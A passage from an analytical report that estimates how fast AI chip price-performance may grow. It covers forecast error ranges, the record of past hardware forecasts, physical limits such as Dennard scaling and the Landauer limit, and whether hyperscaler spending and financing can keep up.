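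Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the latest five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts but were too large overall. The reason seems to be that shocks persist, so a bad year tends to precede another bad year. They added a parameter *θ* for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. The squared error becomes:

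*K*² × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / (1 + *θ*²)

Here is a ten-year forecast of the price-performance of AI chips, starting from the GB300 in 2025.

1. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016. The drift is ln(37) / 9, or 0.40 a year, which is 49%. (In this model the estimate depends only on the first and last observations.)
2. Ten years at that rate gives a central forecast of 54-fold.
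3. No long yearly series exists from which to calculate *K*. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also more volatile, and that *K* is roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement. That gives 0.32.
4. With *m* = 9 and *τ* = 10, the bracket in the simple formula is 10 + 100/9, or 21.1. The standard error is 0.32 × √21.1, or 1.48.
5. Allowing for persistent shocks increases the standard error to 1.97. These are logarithms, so the actual result could easily be *e*^1.97, or about seven times, higher or lower than the forecast.

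The same calculation for shorter horizons gives:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Two-thirds range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.1 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| 5 | 7-fold | 2.3 to 24 | 0.7 to 73 |
| 10 | 54-fold | 8 to 390 | 1.1 to 2,500 |

The ten-year range runs from almost no progress to a 2,500-fold gain. The assumed volatility is plausible, since performance per dollar for AI chips hardly changed in one year and doubled in the next. With 36 past changes instead of nine, the two-thirds range for ten years would narrow to about 11- to 250-fold.

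The prices in the previous section can also be used to check whether the ranges are wide enough for computing. The next table compares those prices with what someone in 2010 would have predicted for DRAM and hard disks using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility. All figures are multiples of what a dollar bought in 2010.

| Forecast from 2010 | Yearly drift | *K* | Central forecast | Low end of 95% range | Actual |
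|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, to 2020 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90 | 2 | 5 |
| Hard disks, to 2020 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330 | 10 | 3 |
| DRAM, to 2026 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1,300 | 9 | about 1 |

DRAM was within the predicted range in 2020, but hard disks were well below it, and by 2026 DRAM was too. If the model were right, a result that low would occur in fewer than one in 40 forecasts. Two technologies are a small sample, and both are well known for slowing down, so this check is somewhat unfair. But Farmer and Lafond also found that progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than predicted. Only four of their technologies are hardware, and most are chemicals and other products that improve slowly, so their claim that breaks in trend are too small and rare to ruin forecasts may be true on average but too optimistic for computing.

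### How have past forecasts turned out?

Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components per chip by 1975 was one of the best, though Tuomi disputes the common claim that it was exactly right. The latest chip in Moore's 1975 data stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but did his calculations as if it had 64,000. If the true number was between 16,000 and 32,000, components had doubled every 13 to 14 months since 1965, not every 12, and the forecast was too high by a factor of two to four.

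Later forecasts of transistor counts have also done well. Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to predict counts for the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the predicted range, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods. This was an easy test, though, because counts double only about twice in four years.

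The chip industry's own experts badly overestimated the growth of clock speed. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a chart that extended clock speed to 2016 using the industry's 2002 roadmap, which represented the consensus of those experts. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual growth fell far short because the exponential trend stopped around 2004.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines is the best-known AI forecast that depends on hardware prices. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI could transform the world economy. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck, so Cotra had to predict how much computation developers would be able to afford. She assumed that one dollar (in 2020 dollars) would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that the price of computation would then halve every 2.5 years.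 According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had spent relatively little time on this part of the model.

H100 rental prices allow a rough check of the 2025 figure:

1. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. Cotra assumed that developers would achieve about a third of peak speed, which makes 330 teraFLOP/s.
2. In an hour, that adds up to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP.
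3. Smaller cloud providers charged $1.49 to $2.99 an hour in late 2025, or about $1.20 to $2.40 in 2020 dollars.
4. A dollar therefore bought between 5 × 10^17 and 10 × 10^17 FLOP.

Customers got 1.2 to 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Cotra had predicted. The forecast was excellent by the standards of the error ranges above, though partly through lucky timing. When H100 rents rose to $2.35 in the first half of 2026, a dollar bought about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP, compared with about 5.5 × 10^17 on Cotra's trend. Her rate of improvement looks more pessimistic if developers buy their chips. She predicted that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which means performance per dollar would grow by 32% a year. That is close to the trend for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, but performance per dollar of purchased AI chips has grown by 49% a year.

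In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) predicted the lowest price of a gigaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts their answers into the units of Cotra's model. The median superforecaster's answers give a starting point of about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, in the middle of the range from H100 rents, but a price that halves only every 4.1 years. At that rate, computation would become about five times cheaper over ten years, compared with 16 times on Cotra's assumption. It is too early to judge the long-run rate, but AI chips have so far improved much faster than the superforecasters expected.

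Some forecasts have been far too optimistic. The 2023 blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compares two predictions for 2030. Computation would become about ten times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth, and nearly 1,000 times cheaper under the accelerating trend on Kurzweil's chart. The post argues that forecasters should take the second possibility seriously because the curve had lasted for 123 years.

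The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, almost exactly the increase implied by a tenfold gain over seven years. The accelerating trend, which started with a doubling time of 0.93 years, implied at least an eightfold gain, about three times what occurred. A surprising new technology could still speed up the gains before 2030.

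Extrapolation can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, some made by experts and some based on time or production trends. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### What can't a trend line show?

A price series shows how fast something improved but not why, so it gives little warning when the cause disappears. Clock speed, for example, rose steadily until chips could not get rid of any more heat, and the earlier speeds gave no sign of that limit. Forecasts based on physics can sometimes do better, as the next section discusses.

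New technology causes the opposite problem. In 2016 the usual measure for graphics processors was 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose circuits. Even a perfect forecast of the price of that arithmetic would have missed nearly all the later progress in AI computing, which came from matrix circuits and lower precision. An analyst therefore has to predict which measure will matter as well as how fast it will grow.

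Shortages are especially hard to handle because analysts have to decide whether a price rise is temporary. After the 2011 floods in Thailand, some companies that had set their prices expecting disks to keep getting cheaper struggled to provide the service they had promised. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that some failed to provide it.

Forecasts of DRAM prices also depend on whether the increase during the 2026 shortage is permanent. In 2020 dollars, DRAM cost $3 per gigabyte in 2020 and about $16 in September 2026. In a random walk, the increase is permanent, and if prices then fall at the pace of the 2010s, DRAM will cost about $7 per gigabyte in 2031. A trend line through the 2010 and 2020 prices gives about $0.50 for 2031. The two forecasts differ 14-fold, although they use the same rate of progress. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how many memory factories manufacturers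 are building and how much of the factories' output AI companies have already reserved.

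## What physical limits do processors face?

Heat is the main limit on processors. It stopped clock speeds from rising around 2004, and it still restricts how much of a chip can run at full speed. Transistors are also getting close to the smallest size that works, so chipmakers increasingly plan to stack them and join several pieces of silicon. The best available estimate is that conventional chips could still become 100 to 250 times as energy-efficient as those of 2026, but this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

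### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about 30 years, engineers could make chips faster without making them much hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power that a chip uses per square millimetre is:

power density = gates per mm² × capacitance per gate × clock speed × voltage²

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical step, and its capacitance is the charge needed to switch it, per volt. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), engineers typically shrank every dimension by a factor of 1.4 per generation. If they also reduce the voltage by 1.4:

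1. Twice as many gates fit in each square millimetre (1.4²).
2. The capacitance of each gate falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. The gates switch 1.4 times as fast.
4. The square of the voltage halves.

Multiplying these factors gives 2 × (1/1.4) × 1.4 × (1/2) = 1. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, lets the chip do almost three times as much work for the same power.

Dennard scaling failed because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor switches off when the voltage on its gate drops below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases this leakage tenfold, so a cut from 300 to 180 millivolts increases it a hundredfold. The 60-millivolt figure depends on the thermal energy of electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not change it. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz,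 Alon et al., 2005) explained that designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and that lowering the supply voltage alone makes a chip slower. Supply voltages fell in proportion to transistor size until about 2001, when they reached 1.3 volts, and have only roughly halved since.

Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. This happens when the insulation is less than about seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Chipmakers fixed this leak in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator that works at a greater thickness, but the new insulator did not solve the threshold problem.

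The industry's official roadmap, which Kurzweil used for his clock-speed chart, did not predict the change. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists the roadmap's projected clock speeds as 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Intel's Pentium 4 came close to the first projection, reaching 3.8 GHz in 2004, but desktop chips in 2016 ran at little more than 4 GHz, about a seventh of the projected speed.

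The error is visible in the roadmap's own tables, which projected that the threshold voltage of fast chips would fall to 3 millivolts by 2016, at which point a transistor would barely switch off. Kahng also warned in his slides that designers were running out of ways to gain speed by using more power, so the industry knew about the problem. The projections were partly targets for suppliers, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the tensions in writing them. According to an online comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, until 2007 the roadmap did not list heat among its reasons for slower growth in clock speed.

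### More cores and dark silicon

Chipmakers responded by adding cores. The power a core uses is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Two cores at half speed can do the same total work as one at full speed, and they can run at a lower voltage because they are slower. If the voltage falls by 30%, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49 times as much power as the single core.

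Adding cores speeds up a job only if programmers can divide it between the cores. Extra cores did little for single tasks, whose speed grew much more slowly after 2004, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). But they kept computations per dollar growing exponentially on Muehlhauser and Rieber's measure.

Adding cores did not solve the heat problem. If the voltage stays constant, shrinking a chip's transistors by a factor of 1.4 doubles the number of gates but reduces the energy per switch by only the same factor. At an unchanged clock speed, each generation therefore uses 1.4 times as much power per square millimetre as the last. If the cooling system cannot remove more heat, only 71% of the chip can run at once after one generation, about half after two, and a quarter after four. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

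Dark silicon makes specialised circuits more attractive. A designer who cannot power the whole chip at once loses little by filling some of it with circuits that run only for certain jobs, such as matrix arithmetic. Better cooling also helps, by letting chips use more power. The power of ordinary processors levelled off in the 2000s, but an H100 uses up to 700 watts and a liquid-cooled Rubin up to 2,300. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that Nvidia also offers an 1,800-watt setting. Choosing 2,300 watts instead increases a rack's power use by 20% and its performance by much less.

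### How much smaller can transistors get?

Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe the size of any part of a transistor. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* recommends other measures, including the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next) and the height of a standard cell (a ready-made block from which designers assemble a chip). Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the area that a piece of logic takes up.

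The table shows the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the leading chipmakers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (2 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | In production | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
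| A10 ("1 nm") | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 ("0.7 nm") | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

If imec is right, density will rise 3.2-fold in 12 years, or one doubling every seven years. Moore's law would require six doublings in that time, a 64-fold increase. Imec's projection may even be optimistic, because the version of the roadmap in Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* puts the A3 node in 2040.

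The gate pitch has almost stopped shrinking because a gate that is too short cannot block the current when the transistor is off, and because every transistor needs room for its electrical contacts. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* covered an earlier industry forecast that both problems would end traditional scaling by about 2024, with the channel under the gate stuck at about 12 nanometres long. The forecast was fairly accurate for the pitch, which was already 45 nanometres in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation of 2023, but chipmakers have kept reducing cell height.

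New transistor shapes make some further shrinking possible. In the previous design, the gate covered three sides of a thin fin of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, which most leading chipmakers are adopting at about 2 nanometres, the gate completely surrounds several thin sheets of silicon. The gate therefore controls the current better, and less current leaks when the transistor is off. Imec expects this design to last until about 2031.

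The next step is to stack transistors. Logic gates need two complementary types, which currently sit side by side, and imec expects chipmakers to start putting one on top of the other around 2033. On the roadmap, the A7 generation is only 22% denser than A10, partly because stacked transistors still need space for wires and contacts. Stacking also concentrates more heat in the same area. Channels only a few atoms thick could allow shorter gates. Intel announced prototypes in 2023, but Wccftech's roadmap does not include them until 2046.

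Chipmakers can also put more silicon in each package. Lithography machines cannot print a single chip much larger than 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia builds Rubin from two pieces of about that size. The second piece costs about as much as the first and uses about as much power, so joining them improves performance per dollar and per joule only slightly, although data travels a shorter distance than between separate packages.

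### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces the disorder inside the computer. The second law of thermodynamics requires disorder elsewhere to increase by at least as much, so the computer must release heat. At 300 K, or 27°C, the minimum heat per erased bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

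The next table gives the energy per operation of two AI chips in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), calculated by dividing each chip's power by its rated speed. The assumed power is 700 watts for the H100 and 1,800 watts for Rubin, the figures Nvidia uses in its comparisons. If Rubin needs 2,300 watts to reach its rated speed, its energy per operation is 28% higher than the table shows.

| Precision | H100 | Rubin |
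|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 10,400 | 13,800 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 710 | 450 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 350 | 103 |
| 4-bit, matrix circuits | no such mode | 51 |

Rubin's 51 femtojoules per 4-bit operation are 18 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but each operation changes many bits inside the chip. If an operation takes 300 transistor switches and each one erases a bit, the minimum is 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Rubin uses about 60,000 times as much. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) similarly estimates that modern logic gates use 1,000 to a million times the Landauer limit per switch.

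### How efficient can conventional chips become?

A conventional chip cannot get close to the Landauer limit, because it needs extra energy to store bits reliably and to send signals along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close it could get. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all current processors.) They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

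energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

| Input | Range at the limit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
| *N*, transistors switched and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth switch each time; real chips also need control circuits |
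| *C*, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | From a tenth of the present value up to the present value |
| *L*, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm in the H100 |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V in current chips |

At the geometric midpoint of each range, switching uses 0.052 femtojoules and the wires use 0.055, for a total of about 0.11. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random values from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. This energy is higher than 0.11 femtojoules because in most draws one of the two energies is well above its midpoint and makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

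The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the paper compares it with this limit by assuming that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, or 3.4 femtojoules at the limit. The table adds Rubin to the paper's comparison.

| Chip and precision | Possible improvement | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 207-fold | 41 to 1,040 |
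| Rubin, 16-bit | 130-fold | 26 to 660 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 240-fold | 48 to 1,200 |

Rubin has more room to improve at 4 bits than at 16 bits because it uses about one-ninth as much energy at 4 bits, rather than one-sixteenth.

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. A 240-fold improvement is nearly eight doublings, so at the recent pace conventional chips would reach the limit in the late 2040s. Progress at a fixed precision has been slower. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose 1.6-fold in about four years, a doubling time of six years.

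The limit also restricts how cheap computation can get. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 7 × 10²⁰ 4-bit operations on Rubin and 1.7 × 10²³ at the central estimate of the limit. Even if conventional chips were free, a dollar could not buy more operations than the second figure unless electricity became cheaper.

The estimate is probably too optimistic for real workloads, because it mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues report that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, moving one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5,000. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, Rubin's memory would use 880 watts at its full speed of 22 terabytes per second, nearly half of the chip's 1,800 watts. Newer memory probably needs less energy per bit, but more efficient arithmetic will not save much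 power if fetching the numbers takes as much energy as before.

Some estimates of the limit are much more pessimistic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation and argues that progress is already flattening. Rubin is rated at half that for 4-bit arithmetic, so 100 femtojoules cannot be the minimum for all precisions.

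### Did GPU progress slow down as forecast?

In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast when GPUs would stop improving, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size, the nanometre figure in the name of a manufacturing generation, makes it 1.3 times as fast. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended both trends until they hit a limit. They assumed that process size would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 nanometres, a little more than the width of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by making each one simpler, until the cores had too few transistors to work well.

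The median dates for these two limits were 2030 and 2033. Progress would end between 2027 and 2035, when the best GPUs would reach 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, not counting matrix circuits.

By late 2026, the leading GPUs had entered that range. Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 130 teraFLOP/s, and AMD's MI300X reached 163 in 2023. Nvidia's progress on this measure has also slowed. The speed of top GPUs doubled every 2.7 years from 2006 to 2021, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, Nvidia's top GPU would have gone from the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s to about 180 by late 2026. Rubin also combines two pieces of silicon to reach 130, and each is no faster than an H100.

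Physical limits did not cause the slowdown, so it is weak evidence that the forecast was right. Nvidia used Rubin's extra transistors for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which the forecast excludes. That kind of arithmetic is still speeding up quickly, so AI computing shows no sign of a plateau yet.

The size limit in the forecast is also questionable, since process size is only a label. Chipmakers plan to sell "0.5 nm" and "0.3 nm" chips with gates about 40 nanometres apart. Still, imec expects this distance, the gate pitch, to stop shrinking in about 2030, the same year as the forecast's first limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu may be right about when transistors stop shrinking but wrong about what that means for AI chips. They acknowledged that they had not accounted for stacked designs or new kinds of hardware.

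### Reversible, optical and brain-like hardware

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to chips that throw away the energy stored in their circuits at every switch. Reversible computers would recover most of that energy. They would also avoid erasing information, so in principle they could use less energy than the Landauer limit, which is the minimum for ordinary computers. No commercial AI chip uses reversible computing, which saves energy only when circuits switch slowly and would require engineers to redesign them completely.

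Light is much closer to widespread use for moving data than for calculating, partly because converting signals between light and electricity uses up some of the savings from optical arithmetic. Nvidia's network switch with built-in optics is in full production, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, and Nvidia says such switches use a fifth as much network energy per byte. However, Chu and colleagues expect the version with ordinary plug-in optics to be more common.

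Other researchers want to calculate with continuously varying voltages, or to store a network's weights inside the circuits that use them, which would avoid much of the data movement. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for such hardware. Rubin's 4-bit mode is already within that range, so new designs will have to aim for the lower end to be worth switching to.

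The brain is the best evidence that much greater efficiency is possible. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain does 30 to 3,000 times as much computation per joule as current AI hardware, though nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted that any alternative would simply take over when transistors stop shrinking, because chipmakers have spent decades and enormous sums refining the current technology, and a rival would need years of investment to catch up.

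## How long can money, factories and electricity sustain the growth?

Cost will probably slow the growth around the end of the decade. If sales of AI computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending will pass 3% of world output in about 2029 and 10% in about 2032. In 2025 and 2026 the tightest limits were the supplies of memory and advanced packaging, which factories can expand only slowly. Electricity shortages have delayed projects but are less likely to stop them. Better chips could reduce the cost, but they take more and more research to develop.

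### How much of the growth comes from spending?

The capacity sold in a year equals the money spent times what a dollar buys, so the growth rates multiply:

growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and price-performance grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the first rate by the second gives spending growth of 1.68-fold, or about 70%, a year.

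The two rates are not exactly comparable. The first measures 8-bit capacity and includes part of 2026. The second starts a year earlier, covers 24 chips and takes fast 4-bit arithmetic into account. As a check, the spending figures that Epoch AI used to calculate price-performance add up to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a 1.63-fold increase.

The split looks less favourable over a longer period. Epoch AI also reports that chips' cost-effectiveness has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, spending must grow 1.9-fold a year for additions to grow 2.5-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of the leading AI supercomputers to yearly 1.6-fold increases in both the number of chips and the performance per chip. Spending grows faster than the number of chips, because more powerful chips cost more. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as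 the P100 did nine years earlier, an increase of 21% a year. Buying 1.6 times as many chips at prices 21% higher costs 1.9 times as much.

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Suppose it reaches that level at the end of the year, when world output is about $120 trillion and growing 3% a year after inflation. The share is then 0.83%, and the time it takes to reach a higher share is:

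years = ln(target share / 0.83%) / ln(growth in spending / 1.03)

| Growth in additions | Growth in price-performance | Growth in spending | 1% of world output | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 1.68-fold | 2027 | 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2.5-fold | 30% | 1.92-fold | 2027 | early 2029 | end of 2030 |
| 2-fold | 49% | 1.34-fold | 2027 | 2031 | 2036 |

These dates are extrapolations that assume spending on buildings, servers and power equipment grows in line with spending on chips. The last column mainly shows that the trend cannot continue indefinitely. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so AI spending equal to 10% of output would take up about two-fifths of all investment.

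A share of 3% is much easier to imagine. Data centres, computing hardware and networking already accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI.

### Can the hyperscalers keep paying?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta do most of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. They had spent over $515 billion since January and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would be little or no growth from the third. One reason is that Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

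Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for all this from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026, and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year while operating cash flow grew only 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between the two, would turn negative. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results; three have negative free cash flow"; 王, 2026) gives the actual figures for that quarter.

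| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | When spending would overtake cash flow, on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

The four companies together paid out $26 billion more than they took in, so their spending overtook their incoming cash at about the time the trend implied. Alphabet and Meta reached that point early, but one quarter can be misleading, and in this one Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Amazon's deficit is better established, because its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was −$42 billion, compared with +$15 billion a year earlier.

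A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. If it pays $5 billion for chips that last five years, the cash leaves at once, but only $1 billion a year counts against profits. All five hyperscalers were still profitable when Epoch AI published its analysis in June. They can also raise outside money, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. However, lenders and shareholders can change their minds quickly. Alphabet's share price fell by more than 12% the day after it announced its results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects free cash flow at six large companies, including SpaceX, to stay negative through 2027 and recover only by 2029.

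Analysts do not expect hyperscalers' capital spending to keep growing 1.68-fold a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. If spending grew 1.68-fold a year from 2026, it would reach about $6.2 trillion in 2030. If spending levels off and price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the computing capacity added each year will grow 1.49-fold annually instead of 2.5-fold.

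The flat forecast may be too low, because analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). They may be reluctant to forecast large increases that companies have not yet announced.

### What happens when frontier developers run out of room?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their AI computing capacity faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, which cannot go on indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity. Their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

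After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total, so to keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its output each year. With price-performance growing 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI argues that this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

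The date depends heavily on the starting share. If the two companies had 27% (the middle of the range estimated earlier) at the end of 2026, they would reach 80% in late 2030. Competition from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which also want more capacity, would bring the date forward.

Even if spending stopped growing entirely, computing capacity would not. Here is an example in which additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60 of the 100 units in the world are less than a year old:

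1. Spending stays flat, but a dollar buys 49% more, so factories add 89 units in the first year. The stock grows 1.9-fold, to 189.
2. They add 133 units in the second year, and the stock grows 1.7-fold, to 322.
3. They add 198 units in the third year, and the stock grows 1.6-fold, to about 520.

The stock therefore grows fivefold in three years, compared with almost sixteenfold at the old rate. The example ignores chips that wear out. Developers could also keep improving their models with the computing power they already had.

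### Will revenue pay for it?

The main reply to these worries is that AI companies' revenue is growing faster than their costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI passed $25 billion in February.

Investors have also lent against future growth. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion went into five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. For the TPU deal, a specially created company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it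 to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth. But most of the lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. The largest part of the equipment debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. These deals imply a cost of roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion, and Broadcom could not guarantee that much debt as easily as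 $30 billion.

Smaller companies already find it harder to raise money. The Information calls capital, not computing power, the main bottleneck in its announcement of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all rent out AI chips. These companies have to borrow heavily before their customers pay, and have no profitable search engine or online shop to help fund their spending.

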